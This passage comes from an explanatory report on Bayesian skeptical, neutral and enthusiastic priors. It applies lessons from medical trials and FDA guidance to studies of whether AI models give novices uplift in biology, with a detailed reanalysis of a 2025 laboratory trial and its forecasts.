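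In the last column, the moderate enthusiast gives a risk ratio below 0.67 a lower probability (8%) than the neutral observer does (18%). A prior concentrated on a moderate benefit makes both harm and a very large benefit less plausible. Similarly, in a misuse study, an enthusiastic prior built from a modest anchor would raise the probability that a model helps, but it could lower the probability of extreme uplift, which may be the outcome that most concerns a safety team.

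The earlier studies produced the most favourable posterior, but two of the three were not randomised. Goligher and colleagues therefore gave each earlier patient less weight than a patient in EOLIA. Even when they cut that weight by 90%, the probability of some benefit stayed above 90%. The 48% probability of a very large benefit is much less secure because it depends on counting the earlier studies in full.

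A more serious weakness is that the analysts chose all these priors after the results were public and had not registered the reanalysis in advance. They point out that they kept the original hypothesis and outcome, and that it was too late to survey specialists, whose opinions the trial had already influenced. Once they had an anchor, the 5% rule left them little freedom, but they still had to choose the second anchor, which determined the weight of the most skeptical prior. They defend that prior as the limit of reasonable doubt because no modern ECMO study of 264 patients existed to justify a stronger one.

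If these percentages had come from a misuse study in which 46% of people succeeded with a model and 35% without it, the developer could truthfully have reported no significant uplift. Yet under a strongly skeptical prior, the probability of some uplift would have been nearly 90%.

### Eighty-eight trials from one year

One trial can't show how often the prior affects the conclusion. Wijeysundera and colleagues collected 88 randomised trials, with a median of about 500 participants, that four leading medical journals published in 2004. They called the 39 trials with a significant benefit positive and the other 49 negative. For each trial they built skeptical and enthusiastic priors from the designers' anchor. They tested the positive results against the skeptical prior and the negative results against the enthusiastic prior, as the 1994 method recommends.

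| Number of trials in which the reader ends up | Positive trials: neutral | Positive trials: skeptical | Negative trials: neutral | Negative trials: enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 95% sure of some benefit | 39 | 34 | 5 | 15 |
| More than 90% sure of some benefit | 39 | 38 | 9 | 21 |
| More than 50% sure of the benefit the designers assumed | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 95% sure of the benefit the designers assumed | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

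Under the skeptical prior, the probability that the treatment helped was still above 95% in 34 of the 39 positive trials. Support for large effects was much weaker. Under the same prior, an effect at least as large as the designers' anchor was more likely than not in only nine trials. Under the neutral prior, the probability that the treatment cut the risk by more than 40% was also below 70% in 17 of the 39 positive trials.

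The negative trials were less decisive. Under the neutral prior, the median probability of some benefit was 67%, and the middle 90% of these trials ranged from 2% to 97%. Under the enthusiastic prior, which starts with a 95% probability of benefit, a benefit was still more likely than not in 44 of the 49 trials. In 15 trials, that probability rose above 95%, even though journals would have reported the results as non-significant.

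The third row shows only one negative trial in which the designers' full effect was still more likely than not under the enthusiastic prior. This is weak reassurance, because the probability of an effect at least that large starts at 50% under that prior and falls whenever the observed effect is smaller than the anchor. Almost any negative trial of reasonable size would therefore bring it below 50%. A safety team would need to know how many trials brought it below 5% or 1%, which a count of the trials above 50% doesn't show.

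Wijeysundera and colleagues recommend that journals print several posteriors beside the usual p-values. They adopt an earlier suggestion from Spiegelhalter's group that a "Results" section give the data and an "Interpretation" section show how readers with different priors should respond. They see grounds for a confirmatory study if a skeptic remains unconvinced after a positive trial, and for more research if an enthusiast remains hopeful after a negative one. They also suggest that such disagreements may explain why doctors are slow to adopt some treatments that trials have supported.

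These were large, expensive trials in the most selective journals, and they still left many enthusiasts unmoved. Most uplift studies are much smaller.

### What the FDA accepts

Most reports under three priors still come from researchers who reanalyse published trials. In its non-binding draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA expects a company to specify one main prior in advance, justify it, and show how much the result depends on it. The FDA says skeptical priors have not been standard in drug development, but might be appropriate when several closely related drugs have already failed or when a new drug is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement over an existing one.

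The draft also accepts skeptical and enthusiastic priors as possible safeguards against stopping a trial too early.

The draft expresses success as a condition on the posterior:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The FDA describes three ways to set a and c:

- **By the false positive rate.** The company chooses c so that a useless drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time, the usual standard for a one-sided test.
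- **By reading the probability directly.** If the posterior probability of benefit is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, and the regulator decides whether that is small enough. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew before the trial.
- **By the cost of mistakes.** The company and the regulator weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and set the thresholds to minimise the expected loss.

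The third approach suits misuse studies best, because wrongly declaring a model safe could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. The second would be hard to apply to a skeptical or enthusiastic prior alone, since each deliberately represents one side of an argument. The 2% in the example would be a fair estimate of the risk only for someone who held that prior.

The agency recommends measuring a prior's influence by its effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would provide the same information. This is the prior weight, counted in patients instead of events. A company can divide it by the size of the planned trial to show how much of the conclusion would come from the prior. The agency also asks companies to simulate trials in which the prior is badly wrong, including trials of a drug that has no effect.

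The data normally overwhelm a neutral prior, but when they contain little information, a very wide prior can distort the estimate by giving weight to values that everyone knows to be unlikely. Uplift studies with only a few successes have this problem, so analysts shouldn't treat the neutral result as the impartial answer between two biased ones.

The FDA's draft Bayesian guidance was mostly well received. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the drug industry's trade group PhRMA called it a substantial step toward modernising statistical practice, though commenters asked for clarifications and more examples. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), welcomed its statement that Bayesian methods can apply in any setting, not only in special cases such as rare diseases. Other regulators are moving in the same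 direction. The RWE Collaborative (2026) at Duke University noted in its comments that the Chinese regulator released guidance on borrowing outside information soon after the draft, and that the European regulator published a concept paper on Bayesian methods.

### The critics and the replies

Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming and two colleagues were warier in their commentary for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They feared that priors chosen by a sponsor would reduce objectivity, and that Bayesian methods would give up the benefits of randomisation and make results depend on strong assumptions that cannot always be verified.

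In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, Gelman rejects the point about randomisation. A Bayesian analysis relies on random assignment just as an ordinary one does, because randomisation lets the analyst treat the difference between the arms as an unbiased estimate of the effect. He accepts the point about assumptions but thinks they are worth making. He argues that the ordinary confidence interval is good enough in a large, clean trial, where a prior makes little difference, but that the ordinary analysis is inadequate in a small or noisy trial, so analysts need to bring in other information.

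Gelman's reply is persuasive for drugs with a long record of related trials. But it also shows that the criticism is strongest when data are sparse, because they then can't reveal that the prior was wrong. As a partial remedy, both sides agree on printing the result under an uninformative prior, or an ordinary estimate, next to any result that depends on an informative prior.

Gelman and his co-authors disagree with the FDA more about false positives. They see why the FDA keeps the 2.5% limit for many trials with uninformative priors. But they argue that the limit means less when there is strong prior information, because it applies to the case where the drug has no effect, which that information may already contradict.

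Supporters of Bayesian methods also disagree with each other. A third commentary, by Harrell, Spiegelhalter and others, praises the approach for directly answering whether a new drug works by giving the probability of benefit. Gelman objects that effects vary between people and settings, and that the important question is how large the average effect is. The 88 reanalysed trials support him, because skeptical and neutral priors mostly led to the same yes-or-no answer after positive trials, while the choice of prior mattered far more for the estimated size of the benefit.

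A reader of Gelman's post asked why a regulator should let a drug company choose the prior at all, and called it a conflict of interest. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to calculate the sample size, so they may propose a prior too, provided that someone checks the justification. The FDA's draft supplies part of that check. A company must list in advance its criteria for using earlier evidence, and must consider evidence that counts against its drug, so that it can't pick only the most favourable studies. An AI developer that pays for a study of its own model has no equivalent reviewer unless it arranges for one.

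### An experiment with AI-assisted code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used skeptical and enthusiastic priors in *Echoes of AI*, a study of whether code written with an AI assistant is easier or harder for the next developer to change. They recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, and ran the experiment in two phases at the end of 2024 and the beginning of 2025.

In the first phase, developers added a search filter to a small recipe website written in Java. They submitted 39 valid solutions written with AI and 37 written without it. In the second phase, 75 new developers added another filter to that code without being allowed to use AI. The researchers randomly gave 40 of them AI-assisted code and 35 unassisted code. The second phase therefore measures how using AI to write code affects the developers who later change it.

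Borg and colleagues compared four outcomes: completion time, how productive the developers felt, the share of the code covered by tests, and CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. They gave each outcome an "optimistic", a "neutral" and a "pessimistic" prior. In the table, N(−0.55, 0.3²) means a normal distribution with mean −0.55 and standard deviation 0.3. The last column gives the probability of harm under the optimistic prior, which is also the probability of benefit under the pessimistic prior.

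| Outcome | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic | Probability of the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (negative is faster) | N(−0.55, 0.3²) | N(0, 1²) | N(0.55, 0.3²) | 3% |
| CodeHealth | N(0.5, 0.5²) | N(0, 1²) | N(−0.5, 0.5²) | 16% |
| Test coverage | N(0.25, 0.5²) | N(0, 1²) | N(−0.25, 0.5²) | 31% |
| Perceived productivity | N(0.25, 0.5²) | N(0, 1²) | N(−0.25, 0.5²) | 31% |

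Borg and colleagues based their optimistic prior for completion time on a GitHub experiment in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a web server, and those using GitHub's Copilot assistant finished about 55% faster. They acknowledge that this figure measures the benefit to the person using AI, not to the next developer who works on the code. They had no comparable figure for the next developer, so for the optimistic prior they assumed that the whole benefit would carry over to someone who had never used the tool.

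The optimist's prior is also weaker than the 55% reduction used as its anchor. The model uses the logarithm of completion time, so the optimist's −0.55 corresponds to a 42% reduction, while a 55% reduction would be −0.80. The pessimist's +0.55 corresponds to taking 73% longer. It mirrors the optimist's value and is not based on a measured slowdown.

### Results under each prior

Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The Bayesian model estimated the effect for code whose original author habitually used AI, and adjusted for that author's skill in Java and for interruptions during the second phase. Under the neutral prior, the next developer needed about 13% less time, with a credible interval from 46% less to 33% more. The probability of any saving was 76%.

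Under the pessimistic prior, the probability of a saving was only 38 or 39%, and Borg and colleagues conclude that they don't yet have a firm result. They describe the change as a fall from 76%, but for a pessimist it was a large rise from the 3% probability that the prior gave a saving before the experiment. A pessimist would still think AI-assisted code probably slows the next developer down, but would now be far from certain.

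For the other outcomes, the choice of prior made little difference:

- **CodeHealth** was about 0.1 points higher for code that a habitual AI user had begun with an assistant, and the probability of some improvement was 98%.
- **Test coverage** rose by about one percentage point, with a 91% probability of some increase.
- **Perceived productivity** probably fell, with a probability of 84%, but the credible interval included large effects in both directions.

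This agreement is less impressive than it looks, especially for the last two outcomes. Their optimistic priors gave harm a probability of 31%, where the medical recipe would give it 5%. The optimistic and pessimistic priors differed only mildly, so their similar conclusions are little evidence of the strength of the data. The CodeHealth priors were somewhat firmer, although a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale may fall within any sensible range of equivalence.

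The experiment was also smaller than planned. The researchers had calculated that the second phase needed 128 developers for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%, or about 17% for a small effect. The timings were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or stopped and came back later, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the developers' own estimates. In the model, interruptions lengthened the task by about 174%, far more than the 13% saving.

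The researchers assigned the second group of developers at random, but developers in the first group largely chose whether to use AI. Those who like AI assistants might write different code even without them, so random assignment doesn't remove every difference between the two kinds of code. Adjusting for skill and experience deals with only part of this problem.

### What a prior centred on harm changes

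The pessimistic priors in this experiment are centred on harm, whereas the skeptical priors in the medical trials are centred on no effect. None of the experiment's priors represents the ordinary skeptical view that AI assistance makes little difference to the next developer. The neutral prior is centred on zero but is wide enough to allow a sevenfold change in completion time in either direction.

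The updating formula gives such a skeptic, whose prior for completion time is as narrow as the pessimist's but centred on zero, a probability of about 72% that AI-assisted code saves time. It gives the optimist about 95%. These figures are approximate because the full model is more complicated than the formula, which gives the pessimist 29% instead of the reported 38 or 39%. Even so, a conventional skeptic would have stayed close to the neutral reader's 76%, so the large drop under the pessimistic prior comes almost entirely from centring it on harm.

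Where a skeptical prior is centred affects what readers can conclude when the analysis doesn't support a benefit. With a prior centred on zero, that result means the data are too weak to overcome ordinary caution, but with a prior centred on harm, the data may only be too weak to overcome a specific prediction of harm, which needs evidence of its own. A critic could dismiss any finding of benefit by centring the prior on a large enough harm.

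For a question about safety, the pessimist is a suitable reader to convince. Borg and colleagues report finding no consistent warning signs of code becoming harder to maintain, and that finding should be tested against the view of a reader who expected such damage. For completion time, this reader still gives a slowdown a probability of about 61%. In a misuse study, the reader to convince is the enthusiast. "Pessimistic" would be ambiguous there, since it could describe someone who expects the model to be useless or someone who expects it to be dangerous.

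## Forecasts, surveys and benchmarks as sources of priors on AI uplift

Designers of drug trials can often base their priors on earlier trials of similar drugs. Very few trials of misuse uplift exist, so analysts need other sources. Any forecasts of a study's result, and the effect its designers assumed when choosing the sample size, can both be converted directly into an odds ratio. Risk surveys and biology benchmark scores are harder to convert, but they help analysts judge whether that odds ratio is believable and how soon it will go out of date.

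### Predictions for the 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the $1.9 million laboratory trial with 153 novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The primary outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence, three tasks that model the main steps in making a virus. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and use cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself (virus production).

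In August 2025 Active Site approached a team of forecasting researchers, who collected predictions before the results were in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people whose past predictions have proved accurate). Each person predicted what percentage of novices in each arm would complete all three tasks.

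The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the AI arm, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Forecasters thought the tasks were easier than they were and expected much more help from the models than the trial found.

Hong and colleagues had been more optimistic than the forecasters when they designed the trial. They based their sample size on assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which gave a trial with 75 people per arm a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the forecasters' rates had been right, the chance would have been only about 75%.

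| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 2.71 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 | 2.16 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 2.93 |

The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest from the truth, but they expected the smallest relative effect. They seem to have thought that many novices would succeed without a model. Superforecasters came closest on both rates. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers later became known, and the 15 best respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, although the ordering of the groups held in more than 75% of resamples of the forecasts.

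Parry and colleagues took the median for each arm separately, so the odds ratio of 2.71 compares two typical answers and may not be the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind. The designers' assumed uplift is larger than the forecasters' when measured as an odds ratio but smaller as a risk ratio, because the designers assumed higher success rates.

### How much to discount a forecast

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive, as experiments tended to find larger effects where forecasters expected them. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters,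 and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Given the finding about confidence, analysts who set the width of a prior from forecasters' own certainty would give the most weight to the least reliable forecasters. The 5% rule avoids this by deriving the width from the anchor.

DellaVigna and Vivalt's evidence comes from social science, and laboratory biology has no comparable record. Hong and colleagues nevertheless cite it as consistent with their own experience. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the protocols were still considerably harder for novices than expected.

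Pilot tests are a poor guide to the size of an effect. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, imagine a pilot of 200 patients in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the control group survive. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, but the data would fit anything from −4 to 12 points. If the true benefit were 1 point, the full trial would need 16 times as many patients as researchers would calculate from the pilot's estimate.

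The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging several forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with good records, and shrinking the result toward realistic benchmarks, but it does not specify how far to shrink it. Gelman and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for direct interventions in medicine and social science, which starts from the effect when the treatment works as intended. The rule halves this value because real effects will range from zero to the full value, and halves it again on the assumption that the treatment does nothing for half of the people. The average effect is then a quarter of the starting value.

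The rule would reduce the log odds ratio from the laboratory trial forecasts from 1.00 to 0.25, or an odds ratio of 1.28. This is probably too large a reduction, because the forecasters were predicting the success of a whole arm, including people who would use the models badly or hardly at all. They may therefore have already allowed for some of what the rule corrects.

Discounting the anchor also makes the priors harder to move, because their weight is inversely proportional to the square of the anchor. Even halving the anchor to 0.50 would give each prior a weight of 43 successes. An anchor of 0.25 would raise that to about 173, and no uplift study of the usual size could move the priors. The enthusiast would also expect so little uplift that a null result would hardly be a disappointment.

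It makes more sense to leave the anchor unadjusted and use the skeptical prior to discount the forecasts. The enthusiastic prior is supposed to represent the views of people who expected substantial uplift, and many of the 77 respondents did. Their forecasts turned out to be wrong, which would make them a bad basis for a single best estimate, but they are still a sound basis for this prior.

### What the risk surveys measure

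The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters. Respondents estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. They then estimated the risk again, supposing that AI had acquired some new capability.

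The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell to 0.4% if companies also blocked attempts to get round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

These answers can't supply the centre of a prior, because the experts were told to assume a level of uplift and then estimated its consequences. They are more useful for setting the range of equivalence, since they suggest how much uplift would matter. Parry and colleagues asked a more closely matched question, in which a repeat of the laboratory trial finds success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. Under that assumption, the median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Those success rates correspond to an odds ratio of 6.3, so these forecasters thought it would take an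 effect far larger than the anchor to double the risk.

Experts can also err in the other direction. Most respondents to the earlier survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched one by April 2025. Specialists therefore underestimated how soon models would become strong, even though they overestimated how much strong models would help novices. A discount based on overestimated treatment effects should not be applied to forecasts of what models can do.

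### From a benchmark score to a prior

Benchmarks give the most striking grounds for enthusiasm. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

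Uplift is a difference between two groups of people, and none of these scores estimates it. A benchmark usually measures a model working alone or compares agents with experts. A model could answer 90% of questions correctly and still provide no uplift, if novices could find the same answers online or could not act on them. To get an odds ratio from the score, an analyst would have to guess how much of the model's knowledge novices could use in the laboratory.

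Hong and colleagues suggest why much of the ability that models show on benchmarks may not reach novices. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though the people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Active Site compares scoring well on benchmarks to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

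Benchmarks may also be tidier than laboratory work. Those that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, therefore introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. These tasks should make scores more realistic, but they still test the agent, not a person using it.

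*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. In October 2026, Turner and colleagues received a grant to study how scores track laboratory ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Until someone measures that relationship, benchmark scores can justify taking the enthusiast seriously, but they can't be used to decide where to centre the enthusiast's prior.

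The gap is probably narrower for work done entirely on a computer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts the laboratory trial with a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The review concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

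Skeptics about laboratory uplift usually argue that a better chatbot won't make a novice skilled at lab work, because that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. For example, a novice has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach such skills better than text does, and participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

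Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026) reject this reassurance in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. They think biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience.

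A second argument for enthusiasm is that the models in the trial were not accurate enough. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method. A 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method.

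Uplift should grow as models become more accurate if bad advice was the main obstacle, but it should change little if the main obstacle was hands-on skill.

The trial offers some evidence for the second explanation. Its designers expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but many more novices than expected succeeded at it, even without AI. Molecular cloning, where participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, went much worse than expected, and the models often generated incorrect sequences. However, participants could choose which tasks to attempt and when, and Hong and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on any single task. Virus production also had a low success rate, which bad advice about cloning doesn't explain.

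A skeptic may centre the prior for uplift below zero because they expect models to mislead novices. They would have to reconsider that for a model that gives better advice.

### Why priors go out of date

METR reports that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial mostly measured help from models released earlier, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, a developer deciding whether to release a new model would already have been asking about a different system.

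Uplift from a model can also change after its release. METR points out that users may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that other companies can take months to build tools that make it more useful. Laboratory automation could also weaken the skeptic's main argument, because it can reduce the practical skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and repaired some of its failures, and Turner stresses that the work doesn't show that novices could use it to do anything dangerous.

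Forecasters expected slow change. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told respondents the trial's result and asked them about future repetitions of it. The median forecast for the AI arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, these forecasts would imply odds ratios of about 1.07 and 1.75.

An analyst couldn't use these revised forecasts as a prior for the 2025 trial, because that would count the trial's data twice. They could serve as a prior for the next trial, but the 5% rule makes the priors too strong when the anchor is close to zero. An anchor of 1.07 would give each prior the weight of more than 2,000 successes, although the forecasters had seen only nine. For a new generation of models, the analyst would do better to treat the old result as partly relevant and reduce its weight, as Goligher and colleagues did with the earlier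 ECMO studies. How much to reduce it is a judgement, so the analyst should show how the conclusion changes under several weights.

### The priors in numbers

The forecasters' medians provide the anchor for the calculations in the following sections. They are preferable to the designers' assumptions because they come from 77 people who had no sample size to justify. The steps are:

- **Odds of success without AI:** 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136
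- **Odds of success with AI:** 0.27 / 0.73 = 0.370
- **Odds ratio:** 0.370 / 0.136 = 2.71 (before rounding the odds)
- **Log odds ratio:** ln 2.71 = 0.998, or about 1.00
- **Standard deviation of both priors:** 1.00 / 1.645 = 0.61
- **Prior weight:** 4 / 0.61² = 10.7, or about 11 successes

The skeptical prior is therefore N(0, 0.61²) and the enthusiastic prior is N(1.00, 0.61²). The neutral prior is flat and has a weight of zero. Using the designers' rates instead gives an odds ratio of 2.93, a log odds ratio of 1.07, and slightly wider priors.

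| | Forecasters' anchor | Designers' anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor (odds ratio) | 2.71 | 2.93 |
| Prior weight | 11 | 9 |
| Skeptical prior | N(0, 0.61²) | N(0, 0.65²) |
| 95% range of the odds ratio | 0.30 to 3.3 | 0.28 to 3.6 |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 13% | 14% |
| Enthusiastic prior | N(1.00, 0.61²) | N(1.07, 0.65²) |
| 95% range of the odds ratio | 0.82 to 9.0 | 0.81 to 10.5 |
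| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 69% | 72% |

The choice between these two anchors makes little difference. For the invented study with six successes against three, switching from the forecasters' anchor to the designers' raises the skeptic's best guess of the odds ratio from 1.36 to 1.39 and the enthusiast's from 2.45 to 2.53.

Other anchors would give both priors more weight, 18 with the superforecasters' medians and 55 with the virologists'. A skeptic whose prior came from the virologists would need to see 55 successes before the data counted for as much as the prior, and the matching enthusiast would expect an odds ratio of only 1.56. Anchoring on the virologists would make a null result look more reassuring, although their forecasts were the least accurate of any group's.

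Taking only the odds ratio from the forecasts leaves out the forecasters' mistake about how hard the tasks were. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 2.71 implies that 16% succeed with it, well below the 27% that the forecasters predicted. The priors cover only the size of the effect, and everything else, including the success rate without AI, comes from the data.

Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a description of software for building priors, gives the formula for averaging priors such as the skeptic's and the enthusiast's into one, but warns that pooling can hide a genuine disagreement. Here the average would have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.79. It would be less certain than either reader's own prior, and it would not show whether the data had changed the mind of the reader who most needed convincing.

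Anyone who builds these priors now knows the trial's result, a weakness shared with the ECMO reanalysis. But both anchors predate the result, and the 5% rule determines everything else about the priors. The priors also don't rule out large effects. Forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk more than doubled at an odds ratio of 6.3, and the probability of an effect at least that large is about 8% or less under the enthusiastic prior and 0.1% under the skeptical one.

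The anchor comes from a laboratory trial, so it fits studies of written and computer-based tasks less well. The skeptical prior assigns only a 5% probability to an odds ratio above 2.71, which is a demanding standard for tasks at which models already outperform experts.

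## Laboratory trials under three priors

The skeptical and enthusiastic priors built from forecasts both concern Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Applying them to the trial's results shows how much a skeptic and an enthusiast should have changed their views. The trial is by far the largest laboratory study of uplift, but its main outcome depends on nine people.

### How the trial worked

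Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. Participants could spend four hours every weekday in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks.

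Participants received safety training and were told the goal of each task, but they were given no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Two tasks, micropipetting and RNA quantification, were outside the core sequence. Micropipetting was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. RNA quantification measures how much RNA, a genetic molecule, a sample contains.

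The models in the AI arm ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a lack of uplift. In the other arm, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people said they used AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The scientists who judged the samples did not know which arm had produced them. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production to reflect the limited materials participants had received. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one arm.

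### The core sequence

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided Fisher's test for a benefit from AI gives a p-value of 0.76.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that the high failure rates in both arms limited the trial's statistical power.

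The odds ratio is 0.78, so the log odds ratio is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.69. This estimate contains as much information as about 8 successes split evenly between the two arms, whereas the skeptical and enthusiastic priors each contain as much as about 11. The figures in the table come from applying the updating formula, which relies on a normal approximation, to the published counts. Hong and colleagues did not calculate them.

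| Core sequence | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of the odds ratio | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.58 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.37 to 2.2 | 0.20 to 3.0 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Probability of any uplift | 41% | 36% | 84% |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 4% | 9% | 30% |

The trial did almost nothing to settle whether the models helped. Before it, the skeptic put the probability of uplift at 50% and the enthusiast put it at 95%, a gap of 45 percentage points. Afterward, both probabilities were slightly lower, by similar amounts, and the gap was 43 points.

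The neutral reader gives uplift a lower probability than the skeptic does. This happens when the data lean against AI, because a skeptical prior centred on zero pulls any estimate toward zero, including one that suggests harm.

The readers came closer together on large effects. The probability of a doubling fell from 13% to 4% for the skeptic and from 69% to 30% for the enthusiast, which halved the gap between them. They agreed even more about odds ratios above 6.3, the size that forecasters linked to a doubled risk of a major outbreak. The enthusiast's probability of an effect that large fell from about 8% to 0.1%. The neutral reader also ended at 0.1%, and the skeptic ended lower.

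This supports the view in METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's senior authors, that the result was very informative and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. However, a null result ought to convince the enthusiast, and this one reduced the enthusiast's confidence only in a large effect. The enthusiast still gives a 54% probability to an odds ratio above 1.5, the earlier example of a threshold for tightening safeguards, while the skeptic gives it 13%.

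Active Site warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, there would have been five successes with AI and four without. The probability of uplift would then have been 58% for the skeptic, 63% for the neutral reader and 93% for the enthusiast. This would have reversed the neutral reader's view that the models probably didn't help.

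The enthusiast is much harder to persuade. With nine successes, the enthusiast would have thought AI more likely to hinder people than to help them only if about one success had come with AI and eight without it. This threshold uses exact probabilities, because the normal approximation is poor for such a lopsided split. A trial with so few successes had little chance of changing the enthusiast's mind about the direction of the effect, even if the models were useless.

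### Cell culture and the other tasks

Far more people succeeded at cell culture, 53 of 77 with AI and 42 of 76 without it. The odds ratio is 1.79, or 0.58 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.34.

| Cell culture | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of the odds ratio | 1.56 | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.87 to 2.8 | 0.92 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Probability of any uplift | 93% | 96% | 99% |
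| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 20% | 37% | 48% |

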